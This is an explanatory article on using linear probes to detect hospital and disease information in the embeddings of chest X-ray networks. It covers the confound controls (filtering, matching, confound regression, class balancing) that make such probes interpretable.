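# Linear probes for hospital and disease information in medical imaging models, and the controls that make them trustworthy

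## Embeddings, linear probes and the hospital signal in medical images

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test what information they contain. In medical imaging, the network is usually one that detects disease, and the probe tests whether its internal numbers also contain other information about the image, such as the patient's sex, the make of scanner or the hospital that took it. Researchers are particularly interested in the hospital because in many image collections it predicts disease fairly well, even though it isn't part of the disease's biology. A network that relies on the hospital can look accurate on images from the hospitals in its training data and then do worse at a new one.

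### From an X-ray to an embedding

A digital chest X-ray measures roughly 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, which is more than most networks accept. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a common method. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it to DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs. They trained it further to detect one chest disease at a time. Each layer applies small filters to the output of earlier layers. The last of these layers produces 1,024 coarse maps, each a 7-by-7 grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Averaging the values in each map gives one number per map, or 1,024 numbers per image.

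Those 1,024 numbers are the image's embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network produces for an image at a chosen layer, usually the one just before the output. The network computes its disease prediction from the embedding alone, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The numbers have no labels, so a person can't tell what they encode by looking at them.

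### The probe

Write h for the embedding of one image. To test whether h reveals which of two hospitals, A or B, took the image, a researcher computes

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b

and predicts hospital A when the score is positive and hospital B when it is negative. The weights w and the offset b are all there is to fit. If one thinks of each embedding as a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the probe is a flat boundary through that space with one hospital on each side. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that probabilities computed from the scores match the known hospitals as closely as possible. A linear support vector machine, the other common choice, looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. With more than two hospitals, each gets its own score and the highest wins.

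The network stays frozen while the researcher fits w and b, meaning that its weights do not change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. They also noted that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best one.

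The researcher fits the probe on training images and scores it on different images, the test set. Separate test images are needed because, in 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 1,025 points in general position whatever their labels. A probe fitted on a few hundred images can therefore classify them by hospital perfectly even if the embeddings contain no information about hospitals. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe that had overfitted like this would be meaningless, and suggested reducing the number of features where a layer has very many. The training and test images should also come from different patients, since two X-rays of the same chest resemble each other and a probe could score well by using features specific to a patient. Compton and colleagues split the data for their disease networks by patient for this kind of reason, with 80 percent for training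 and 10 percent each for validation and testing.

### Why the probe stays linear

A linear probe is used instead of a stronger classifier because its success is easier to attribute to the embedding. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing an image cannot add information about it, so whatever an embedding reveals about the hospital was already in the pixels. A sufficiently flexible classifier could identify the hospital from the pixels alone, so if it succeeds on the embedding, that may be due largely to the classifier rather than the network. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so it succeeds only if the embedding encodes the hospital in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

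Alain and Bengio showed that how easily a linear probe can read information from a layer is different from how much information the layer holds. They fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. The probe's error on unseen images was 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last. The later layers cannot hold more information about the photograph than the earlier ones, so the error fell because the information had become more accessible to a linear probe. Linear access matters for medical images also because the network's own last step is a weighted sum of the embedding, so the disease prediction can also use anything that a linear probe can recover.

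In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method in language processing, Belinkov (2021) reports an argument against this restriction by Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information an embedding holds. That is right for their question, but less useful for a hospital signal that is plainly visible in the pixels anyway. Belinkov also describes control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels. Linear probes tended to memorise these labels less than flexible probes did.

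The survey traces the approach to 2015 work on word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in language models) and to Alain and Bengio, who proposed the same idea for vision the following year. In their experiments, they mostly used probes to predict the classes that the network had learned to predict, but they pointed out that a probe can target any factor that has labels. The hospital is an easy target because every image in a pooled collection comes with a hospital label.

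### Four collections of chest X-rays

Much of the evidence on chest X-rays comes from four public collections, each from a single institution.

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taken between 2011 and 2016. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the JPEG version that many studies use. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 224,316 images of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital, taken from 2002 to 2017. The NIH collection, released with *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), has 108,948 frontal images taken at the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health between 1992 and 2015; a later version has 112,120. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019)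 contains more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients at Hospital San Juan in Alicante, Spain, taken from 2009 to 2017.

Each of these four collections has one source, so "hospital" and "dataset" coincide in experiments on them. A probe that tells Boston from Alicante may be responding to differences between the two hospitals or to how people later prepared the files. Here, "hospital signal" includes both, because it means anything in an image or embedding that reveals the hospital, site or dataset it came from.

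### How a hospital leaves its mark

Some of the marks are plainly visible text or objects. X-ray equipment writes text showing the image's orientation or the patient's position directly into the pixels. Johnson and colleagues covered dates and patient identifiers in the Boston images with black boxes but kept text of radiological interest, and their reviewers found labels naming the hospital unit, such as "MICU". Technicians also place small metal markers beside the patient to show left and right, and these markers differ between hospitals.

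Other marks affect the whole image. Johnson and colleagues applied histogram equalisation to the Boston images, which redistributes the pixel values so that each level of brightness occurs about equally often. Wang and colleagues resized their images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and rescaled the brightness with default settings stored in the original files. Bustos and colleagues used similar stored settings where they existed but did not resize the images. These steps help with viewing and storage, but they also give each collection its own distribution of brightness and fine texture, whether the lungs are healthy or diseased.

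Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how staff examine them. People too ill to stand have their X-ray taken from the front, often in bed. Bustos and colleagues explain that this view makes the heart look larger than the standard view from behind. Tubes, pacemakers and other support devices appear in 56 percent of CheXpert's training studies and 29 percent of those in MIMIC-CXR, according to labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

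View position could explain part of the hospital signal, but not all of it. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) kept only images taken from behind the patient and trained a network from scratch to identify which of the four collections each image came from. It was correct for at least 99.9 percent of the test images from MIMIC-CXR, NIH and PadChest and 89.7 percent of those from CheXpert, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

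### How the hospital becomes a clue to disease

A hospital signal would be harmless for diagnosis if every hospital had the same share of sick patients. The shares differ a good deal. These are the rates that Compton and colleagues found after restricting the four collections to frontal images and matching up their labels:

| Share of images with label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
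| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| No finding | 34.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% | 36.1% |

Part of the variation arises because emergency departments and outpatient clinics see different patients, and part comes from labelling. For three of the collections, software extracted the labels from radiology reports in English, using different rules for NIH than for the other two. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27 percent of the reports by hand, and a trained model labelled the rest from the Spanish text. A network trained on the pooled images is exposed to the combined difference, whatever its cause.

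If someone pools equal numbers of images from CheXpert and PadChest, then at the rates above, 87 percent of the images with an effusion come from CheXpert, against 39 percent of the images without one. A network that only recognised CheXpert's images and raised its estimate of effusion for them would gain accuracy on the pool, but not within either hospital, where every image has the same source. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

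The same correlation can make a probe's accuracy misleading. If CheXpert images show effusions far more often than PadChest images do, a probe for the hospital can score above chance by detecting effusions, and a probe for effusions can score above chance by detecting the hospital.

### The pneumonia study of 2018

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) made this problem widely known. It used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent from the NIH and 1.0 percent from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling there was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when the radiologist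 raised it as a possibility.

Mount Sinai thus supplied 91 percent of all the pneumonia images in the two larger collections. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861 on the pooled test images. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

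A DenseNet-121 trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the same pool, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. Much of the pooled AUC came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. On the Indiana images, which were not used in training, the network scored 0.815. This was well below 0.931 but above the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on only one of the two hospitals scored in Indiana. The natural comparison therefore shows an inflated internal score more clearly than it shows harm from pooling.

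To isolate the hospital's role, Zech and colleagues drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia was present in 5 percent of each set, and only the division of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9 percent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 percent of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The rise is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana AUCs overlap.

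The team also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped, but in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the 49 regions in the network's final grid were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. A similar network separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with the brightness inverted.

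### What people conclude from a high score

Suppose a probe on a frozen disease-prediction network correctly identifies the hospital for 99 percent of unseen images. Authors and readers tend to draw three conclusions from such a score, each of which needs different evidence: that the hospital can be read from the embedding, that training put that information there, and that the network uses it to predict disease.

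A linear probe measures how well the hospital can be predicted from a weighted sum of the embedding's values. If the test images were separate from the training images and nothing else revealed the answer, a high score shows that such a prediction is possible, at least for images like those in the test.

A network can pass on information from the pixels without having learned anything, so finding that information with a probe does not show that training put it there. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, the layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training, when the weights were still random. A claim about the effect of training therefore needs a comparison with the same network untrained.

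A probe that recovers the hospital from an embedding does not show that the network uses that information to predict disease. The probe's weights w are separate from the weights v that the network uses to compute the disease score v·h + c from the embedding h. If v·w = 0, moving the embedding in the direction w changes the hospital score but not the disease score. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method, and cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property that probes recovered well from a language model did not necessarily hurt its predictions much.

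The pneumonia study provides evidence about whether networks use hospital information, because it varied how much that information could help and pooled accuracy rose and fell with it. It did not use a probe, and the network that identified hospitals so reliably had been trained to do so. The study therefore did not show how much hospital information remains in the embedding of a network trained only to detect disease. Compton and colleagues measured this in 2023.

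## Holding disease fixed to test for hospital, and hospital fixed to test for disease

Compton and colleagues trained 90 networks, one for each combination of ten training sets and nine labels. Four of the training sets each came from a different hospital, and the other six combined two of those hospitals, one set for each possible pair. Seven labels were diseases: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema, effusion, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The other two were "Any", which was positive when at least one of the seven diseases was, and "No Finding".

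They then cut each hospital's test set to the size of the smallest, about 10,000 images, and passed all four sets through every network, including sets from hospitals that the network had not seen in training. For each image, they knew the hospital and whether the image had the label that the network had learned to detect. They trained linear support vector machines on the resulting embeddings to predict one of these while holding the other constant.

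### Fixed and predicted attributes

The fixed attribute is the one that researchers hold at a single value by discarding all other images. The predicted attribute is the one that the probe learns to tell apart. Compton and colleagues used these combinations:

| Question | Fixed attribute | Predicted attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which hospital took the image? | Disease label, at 0 or at 1 | Hospital: each of the six pairs, and all four together |
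| Is the disease present? | Hospital: each of the four in turn | Disease label: 0 or 1 |

Suppose a network has been trained to detect pneumonia in CheXpert images. To test it for hospital information, one can keep only the test images labelled with pneumonia and train a probe to separate MIMIC-CXR from NIH. Every remaining image has the same pneumonia label, so detecting pneumonia can't help the probe. One can train a second probe the same way on the images without the label. To test the network for disease information, one can keep only images from MIMIC-CXR and train a probe to separate those with pneumonia from those without. These images all come from the same hospital, so hospital information can't help this probe.

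This gives up to fourteen hospital probes and four disease probes for each network. Compton and colleagues subsampled the classes to equal size before fitting each probe, and left out combinations with too few images. Some combinations were very small. For example, only 0.31 percent of PadChest images have a pneumothorax label, or about 31 in a test set of 10,000.

### Near-perfect for hospital, 70 to 80 percent for disease

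The hospital probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out images, regardless of which disease the network had learned to detect or which hospitals it had trained on. The disease probes reached only about 70 to 80 percent accuracy, although the networks had learned to detect disease.

The most informative result is that a network trained only on CheXpert produced embeddings that separated NIH images from PadChest images. It had no reason to learn this difference, since it never saw an image from either and all its training images came from one hospital. A network can therefore carry a strong hospital signal without having learned the hospital as a shortcut.

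Atelectasis was a partial exception. The hospital could be identified 93 percent of the time from the embeddings of networks trained on that label, compared with 99 percent for the others. Compton and colleagues connect this to their finding that equalising disease rates between hospitals failed to improve the networks most often for atelectasis. They cite a theoretical argument that equalising can fail when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. The six-point gap is weak evidence for that explanation, because it was measured on one training run per network and 93 percent is still a high score.

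The team also checked whether a few of the embedding's 1,024 features carried the hospital signal. They sampled probes for three hospital pairs and three labels and plotted the weights. The weights were roughly even, with no outliers, and the team concluded that the signal is spread across the embedding and would be hard to remove. Even weights show that many features contribute to the probe, but a few might be enough, because a support vector machine normally penalizes the sum of its squared weights. If two features carry the same information, giving each a weight of 0.5 incurs half the penalty of giving one of them a weight of 1. Fitting probes to ten or twenty features at a time would test whether the probe needs many.

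### What the scores would mean without a fixed attribute

Fixing an attribute throws away data, so it is worth calculating what it prevents. The "Any" label is positive in 70.35 percent of CheXpert images and 23.03 percent of PadChest images. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers from each and does not filter. A classifier that knew only the "Any" label could guess CheXpert when it was positive and PadChest when it was negative. It would be right for 70.35 percent of the CheXpert images and for the 76.97 percent of PadChest images that are negative:

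accuracy = ½ × 0.7035 + ½ × 0.7697 = 0.737

A perfect disease detector with no other information about the image would thus appear to identify the hospital 73.7 percent of the time.

The reverse calculation has one more step, because a disease probe needs equal numbers of positive and negative images. Of the positive images in the pool, CheXpert supplies 0.7035 / (0.7035 + 0.2303), or 75.3 percent. Of the negative images, PadChest supplies 0.7697 / (0.7697 + 0.2965), or 72.2 percent. A classifier that knew only the hospital, and guessed "disease" for every CheXpert image, would score

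accuracy = ½ × 0.753 + ½ × 0.722 = 0.738

This is as good as the real disease probes, which scored 70 to 80 percent. Unless the hospital is held fixed, a disease score in that range is no evidence that the embedding contains anything about disease.

The same two formulas, applied to other rates reported by Compton and colleagues, show that the two directions can differ a great deal:

| Label and hospitals | Share positive | Label alone identifies hospital | Hospital alone identifies label |
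|---|---|---|---|
| Any, CheXpert and PadChest | 70.35% and 23.03% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Edema, CheXpert and PadChest | 26.01% and 1.23% | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| Pneumothorax, CheXpert and PadChest | 9.25% and 0.31% | 54.5% | 74.6% |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 6.82% and 1.31% | 52.8% | 67.7% |

Knowing whether an image shows a rare disease helps little in predicting the hospital, because most images from both hospitals lack the disease. No single label in the table could bring a hospital probe close to 99 percent, even without filtering. But when the researcher balances the classes for a disease probe, half of the images have the disease, and nearly all of those may come from one hospital. For pneumothorax, CheXpert would supply 97 percent of them. So in these collections, holding the other attribute fixed matters more for the disease probe than for the hospital probe.

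### Other diseases remain after filtering on one

Keeping only the images without pneumonia removes only 2.43 percent of CheXpert and 4.84 percent of PadChest, and the other six diseases remain. Because "Any" includes pneumonia, the share of remaining images with at least one of those six can be calculated exactly. It is (70.35 − 2.43) / (100 − 2.43), or 69.6 percent, for CheXpert and 19.1 percent for PadChest. A classifier given only whether any of the six was present would identify the hospital 75.2 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the 73.7 percent that "Any" gave before the filter, because the filter removed a larger share of the sick patients from PadChest than from CheXpert.

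Keeping only images where "Any" is 0 removes all seven diseases but can leave other findings. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on a model that edits chest X-rays, lists the fourteen findings that the labelling software for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert looks for. They include lung lesions, lung opacity, fractures and support devices, none of which count towards "Any". Assuming no image is positive for both "Any" and "No Finding", 30 percent of the CheXpert images with "Any" at 0 are labelled "No Finding", compared with 75 percent of those from NIH. Guessing the hospital from the "No Finding" label alone would therefore be right 72 percent of the time.

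"No Finding = 1" is a stricter filter than "pneumonia = 0" because it is meant to exclude every disease the labellers looked for, not only pneumonia. It leaves fewer images, roughly 900 from CheXpert's share of the test set, but the probe can no longer gain much from differences in how sick the patients are. Compton and colleagues in effect ran this test, since ten of their 90 networks had "No Finding" as their label and they tested each network with its label fixed at 1 and at 0. They report near-perfect hospital scores for all nine labels, so differences in recorded disease are unlikely to explain much of the result.

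### Patients still differ when the label is the same

Filtering images by disease can also change the mix of patients. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that the share of images labeled "No Finding" falls from 63 percent for patients aged 18 to 40 to 23 percent for those over 80 in MIMIC-CXR, and from 20 percent to 4 percent in CheXpert. Before filtering, patients under 40 account for 14.8 percent of MIMIC-CXR images and 13.9 percent of CheXpert images. Among the images with no finding, those shares work out to 23.5 and 28.4 percent, so the filter creates a small age difference between the datasets where there was almost none. This difference matters little here, since knowing the patient's age group would identify the hospital only 53 percent of the time.

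Other pairs differ more. *RoentMod* used only images of adults taken from behind the patient, which removes the difference in view, but the patients still differed in age and sex. The average age was 47.8 years in the NIH images and 57.1 in CheXpert's, and 47 percent of the NIH patients were female, compared with 38 percent of CheXpert's. If ages at each hospital roughly follow a normal distribution, guessing the collection from a patient's exact age would be right a little over 60 percent of the time.

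Organ outlines may reveal much more. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell the same four collections apart after removing most of each image. With the image cropped to the lungs and the top corners blacked out, their best network was right 99.3 percent of the time. They then traced the organs with segmentation software and kept only the outlines, as white lines one pixel wide. This removed all text, brightness and texture, but the network was still right for 88.6 percent of images, compared with 25 percent by chance.

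Some of that accuracy probably reflects the patients' build and how staff positioned them. Some may reflect disease, because Dack and Dai did not hold the diagnosis fixed and an enlarged heart has a larger outline. The tracing software may also make different mistakes on each hospital's images, which would let differences in image processing affect the outlines. Still, the experiment shows that a probe could identify the hospital fairly accurately without the markers or brightness differences that people usually mean by a hospital's signature.

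Severity is harder to hold fixed because the labels do not record it. An outpatient with a small pneumothorax and an intensive-care patient with a large one have the same label. Rafferty and Rajan point out that critically ill patients are over-represented in MIMIC-CXR, and that breathing tubes and chest drains in their images indirectly show how ill they are. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the NIH test set (63 percent) also showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If another hospital used drains less often or took its X-rays earlier, a probe could tell the two hospitals apart by detecting drains, even if every image had the pneumothorax label.

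### Fixing the hospital leaves the scanner free

The disease probe has a similar problem, because departments and equipment can still vary within one hospital. Pedersen and colleagues divided PadChest by scanner make. Philips and Imaging Dynamics scanners took almost the same number of images, but across the whole dataset 344 of the 383 images with a pneumothorax came from the Philips scanner. By the same calculation as before, knowing only the scanner would give 70 percent accuracy on a class-balanced pneumothorax test, even though all the images come from one hospital.

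They trained linear probes on MedCLIP, a frozen network pre-trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and their results fit this concern. The final pneumothorax probe had an AUC of 0.875 on all the PadChest test images, but 0.801 on the Philips images alone and 0.852 on the Imaging Dynamics images alone. The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC for either scanner, which suggests that the probe gained from ranking one scanner's patients above the other's, as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. This evidence is weak because only four of the Imaging Dynamics test images had a pneumothorax. For cardiomegaly, the two scanners had almost equal numbers of cases, so information about the scanner could hardly have helped the probe.

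Some of the 70 to 80 percent that Compton and colleagues' disease probes scored could come from differences between scanners or wards within each hospital. This share would differ by disease, and measuring it would require scanner records.

### The same label can mean different things

Filtering relies on labels, which contain errors. In an example Rafferty and Rajan give from MIMIC-CXR, the radiologist wrote that there was no consolidation "to suggest pneumonia", but the software recorded pneumonia. Labelling systems also differ. CheXpert keeps uncertain findings as a separate category, while the NIH labels often reduce them to yes or no. PadChest has no "No Finding" label, so Rafferty and Rajan used its "Normal" label instead.

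Suppose that 90 percent of the images labelled with pneumonia at one hospital really show it, but only 60 percent do at another. Among images with this label, a probe that detected true pneumonia would identify the hospital 65 percent of the time. The "No Finding" label has the same weakness. It is far more common in the NIH images than in CheXpert's, and differences in the patients' health probably don't explain the whole gap.

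Extra labels can help only if they are accurate. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images that software had marked as having no drain and found a drain in three. They also found that PadChest included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

These leftover differences don't undermine the claim that one can read the hospital from the embedding, because a hospital's patients and labelling habits are part of what reveals it. They do matter for the claim that the embedding encodes scanners, markers or file processing. To support that claim, a researcher first has to remove the differences between patients, and there are two common ways to do this.

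### Matching patients

Matching means choosing a subset of images in which the unwanted variable no longer differs between the classes. To match NIH and CheXpert on age and sex, one could pair each NIH image with a CheXpert image of a patient of the same age and sex, then discard the unpaired images. Matching is easy to explain and makes no assumption about how age or sex affects the embedding. But it discards many images and may leave almost none when the disease is rare.

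Matching can also inflate scores. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict the sex of 217 people from brain scans without letting the classifier use brain size. Brain size alone predicted sex with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.8. Matching removed up to 46 percent of the participants. They expected the score to fall because the classifier had less data and could no longer use brain size, but it rose in many of their analyses.

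They traced the increase to the people whom matching discards. In a simulation they chose to show the effect clearly, a classifier misclassified 75 percent of the discarded samples but only 20 percent of those that remained, so discarding samples raised accuracy from 59 to 80 percent. The brain scans showed the same effect, but it was smaller. The inflation was greatest when the scans shared little variation with the unwanted variable, and it disappeared in simulations with almost no signal.

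The higher score correctly describes the matched group, but that group isn't the population anyone wants to know about, and Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they applied the classifier outside it. The risk is smaller for hospital probes, because a score of 99 percent has almost no room to rise. A disease probe at 75 percent could rise after matching, and the increase would be hard to interpret.

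### Regressing out age and sex

Confound regression keeps all the images and changes the embeddings. For each of the 1,024 numbers, the researcher fits a line that predicts it from the unwanted variable, and keeps only what the line fails to predict. With age as the variable, the corrected value of the j-th number is

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × age)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the intercept and slope that fit that number best. The probe then trains on the corrected embeddings. With several variables, such as age and sex, each gets its own slope.

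The result depends on which images the researcher uses to fit the lines. Snoek and colleagues first fitted them on the whole dataset, before splitting it into training and test sets, and the scores for predicting sex often fell below chance. A classifier with no information should score at chance, so a lower score means it had learned something reliably wrong.

Suppose age differs strongly between the two hospitals, and one number in the embedding has no real connection to the hospital. Removing age with a line fitted on all the images makes that number's correlation with age exactly zero across the whole dataset, which also pushes its correlation with the hospital close to zero. If the number still has a slight positive correlation with the hospital in the training images by chance, it must have a slight negative one in the test images to keep the overall correlation near zero. The probe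 therefore learns a relationship that is reversed in the test images. This effect adds up over many features. With 1,000 features of random data and an unwanted variable identical to the predicted one, Snoek and colleagues got an accuracy of 0 percent. An embedding of 1,024 numbers is about that size, so a low hospital score after this kind of correction could easily be an artefact.

The solution is to fit the lines on the training images only, then use the same slopes to correct the test images. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, the lines are refitted each time. With this change, predictions on random data scored at chance. In the brain scans, the score for predicting sex fell below the uncorrected score but stayed above chance, as expected if brain size had supplied some but not all of the information. Snoek and colleagues recommend this version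 over matching and over whole-dataset regression.

Older results may need another look for this reason. Snoek and colleagues describe a study of Huntington's disease by Kostro and colleagues, in which regressing out the scanner site reduced accuracy considerably, but only when site and diagnosis were correlated. The classifier may have relied on the site, but the drop could also come from the correction method. Snoek and colleagues list the study among those that corrected the whole dataset at once, which causes a bias that also grows with the correlation between the unwanted variable and the predicted one.

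### When regression adds information

Regression can also put back the information that it is supposed to remove. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested this by treating the predicted variable itself as the unwanted one, so a successful correction should have left the features unable to predict it. In data on bank customers, a small decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests) had an AUC of 0.75 before the correction and 0.98 after. They then shuffled every feature to remove any real information. The AUC was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the information must have come from the correction.

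One cause is the limited precision of recorded values. If a feature contains only whole numbers and the regression subtracts 0.01 from one group and 0.02 from the other, the decimals identify the group. A decision tree can find such tiny differences but a linear classifier mostly can't, which is another reason to keep the probe linear. Logistic regression lost accuracy after the correction, as it should. Hamdan and colleagues suggest the shuffling test as a check, although it missed the problem in one of their examples. The problem also seems to occur in practice. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, predictions improved slightly after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education, and they concluded that the correction had leaked information.

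### Choosing between them

For a linear hospital probe on a large collection, regression fitted on the training images is usually the better way to control for age and sex, because it keeps the sample size and avoids the bias from discarding difficult cases. Its main weakness is that it removes only linear effects. If an embedding number is high for both the young and the old, a line will miss most of that pattern, and matching would handle it better. Filtering is the simplest option for variables with few values and plenty of images in each, such as the view.

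A fall in the score after regression shows how much information age and hospital share, but the probe may have relied on age for only part of it. The regression removes everything that age can predict linearly, including hospital differences that only happen to correlate with age. If CheXpert's patients are older and its images are also darker, removing age will also remove part of the brightness difference.

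Neither method works if the hospitals share no values of the unwanted variable. If one hospital uses only Philips scanners and the other uses none, there are no images to match, and regressing out the scanner also removes the hospital information. Answering the question then requires different data, such as PadChest, which has images from two makes of scanner in one hospital. A probe could be trained on these images to predict the scanner with both hospital and disease fixed.

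Whichever method researchers choose, they can check it by running the complete analysis again on the unwanted variables themselves, as Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) recommend in *The same analysis approach*. For a hospital probe, this means training the same classifier on age, sex and view, without the embedding. Before any correction, its score shows how much those variables could contribute, and after matching it should be close to chance. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* used this approach to compare regression with two forms of matching. It tested whether sex and recruitment site alone could predict drinking, and whether the brain scans still predicted sex and site after each correction.

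## Class balancing and what counts as chance

Holding the disease fixed stops a hospital probe from gaining accuracy by detecting disease, but the probe can still gain accuracy by favoring the hospital that supplies more images. After Compton and colleagues kept only frontal images, MIMIC-CXR had about 243,000 and PadChest about 100,000. A classifier that always predicted "MIMIC-CXR" would be right 71 percent of the time. A probe can learn to do this through its offset b, without using the embedding.

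Compton and colleagues cut the four test sets to the same size, but filtering by disease makes them unequal again. About 419 of 10,000 MIMIC-CXR images and 31 of 10,000 PadChest images have a pneumothorax label, so a probe that always answers "MIMIC-CXR" would be right for 93 percent of the pneumothorax images from these two hospitals. A disease probe that always answers "no pneumothorax" would likewise be right for 99.7 percent of PadChest images, but it would never find a case.

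### Subsampling, weighting and balanced accuracy

Compton and colleagues randomly discarded images from the larger classes until P(Y=k) = 1/K, where Y is the predicted attribute and K is the number of classes. Each hospital then makes up half of a two-hospital set or a quarter of a four-hospital set. The chance level is 1/K, the expected accuracy of a classifier with no information about the image. This holds however the classifier guesses, because every answer is right for the same share of images.

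Class weighting keeps all the images and changes how much each one counts when the researcher fits the probe. With n images in K classes, and nₖ images in class k, each image in class k gets the weight n / (K × nₖ). For the full MIMIC-CXR and PadChest collections, the weights are 0.71 and 1.72, which gives both hospitals the same total weight. Weighting can't make up for a lack of images, though. In the pneumothorax example, each PadChest image would count 13.5 times as much as one from MIMIC-CXR, and the probe's boundary would depend heavily on 31 images.

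Weighting changes only how the probe is fitted, so an unbalanced test set still needs a score other than ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. In an example from the documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score* in the Python library scikit-learn, a classifier gets three of four samples right in one class and one of two in the other. Its balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625, while its ordinary accuracy is 0.667. A probe that always answers "MIMIC-CXR" gets 100 percent right for one hospital and 0 percent for the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

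The AUC also does not depend on class sizes, because it compares one image from each class at a time. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) used it to score logistic regression on embeddings of CheXpert images because many of the labels were highly skewed. For one label, enlargement of the central part of the chest, always giving the more common answer would be right 94 percent of the time, while the regression's AUC was only 0.652.

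### Comparing tasks with different numbers of hospitals

A balanced accuracy of 50 percent is pure guessing with two hospitals but well above chance with six. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a study of frozen networks for brain MRI, corrects for this with the score

d = max(0, (bAcc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

where bAcc is the balanced accuracy. Chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If a probe has a balanced accuracy of 90 percent with two hospitals, then

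d = (0.900 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.80

and with six hospitals, the same balanced accuracy gives

d = (0.900 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.88

d can be read as the share of images that a probe classifies correctly without guessing, if it guesses evenly among the hospitals for the rest.

The formula can also convert a score back to balanced accuracy. One of Rahbar's networks, pretrained on brain scans, scored 0.948 for identifying which of six sites took a scan, which is a balanced accuracy of 95.7 percent. Another network scored 0.153 at one of its layers for autism diagnosis, a two-class task. That score converts to 57.7 percent.

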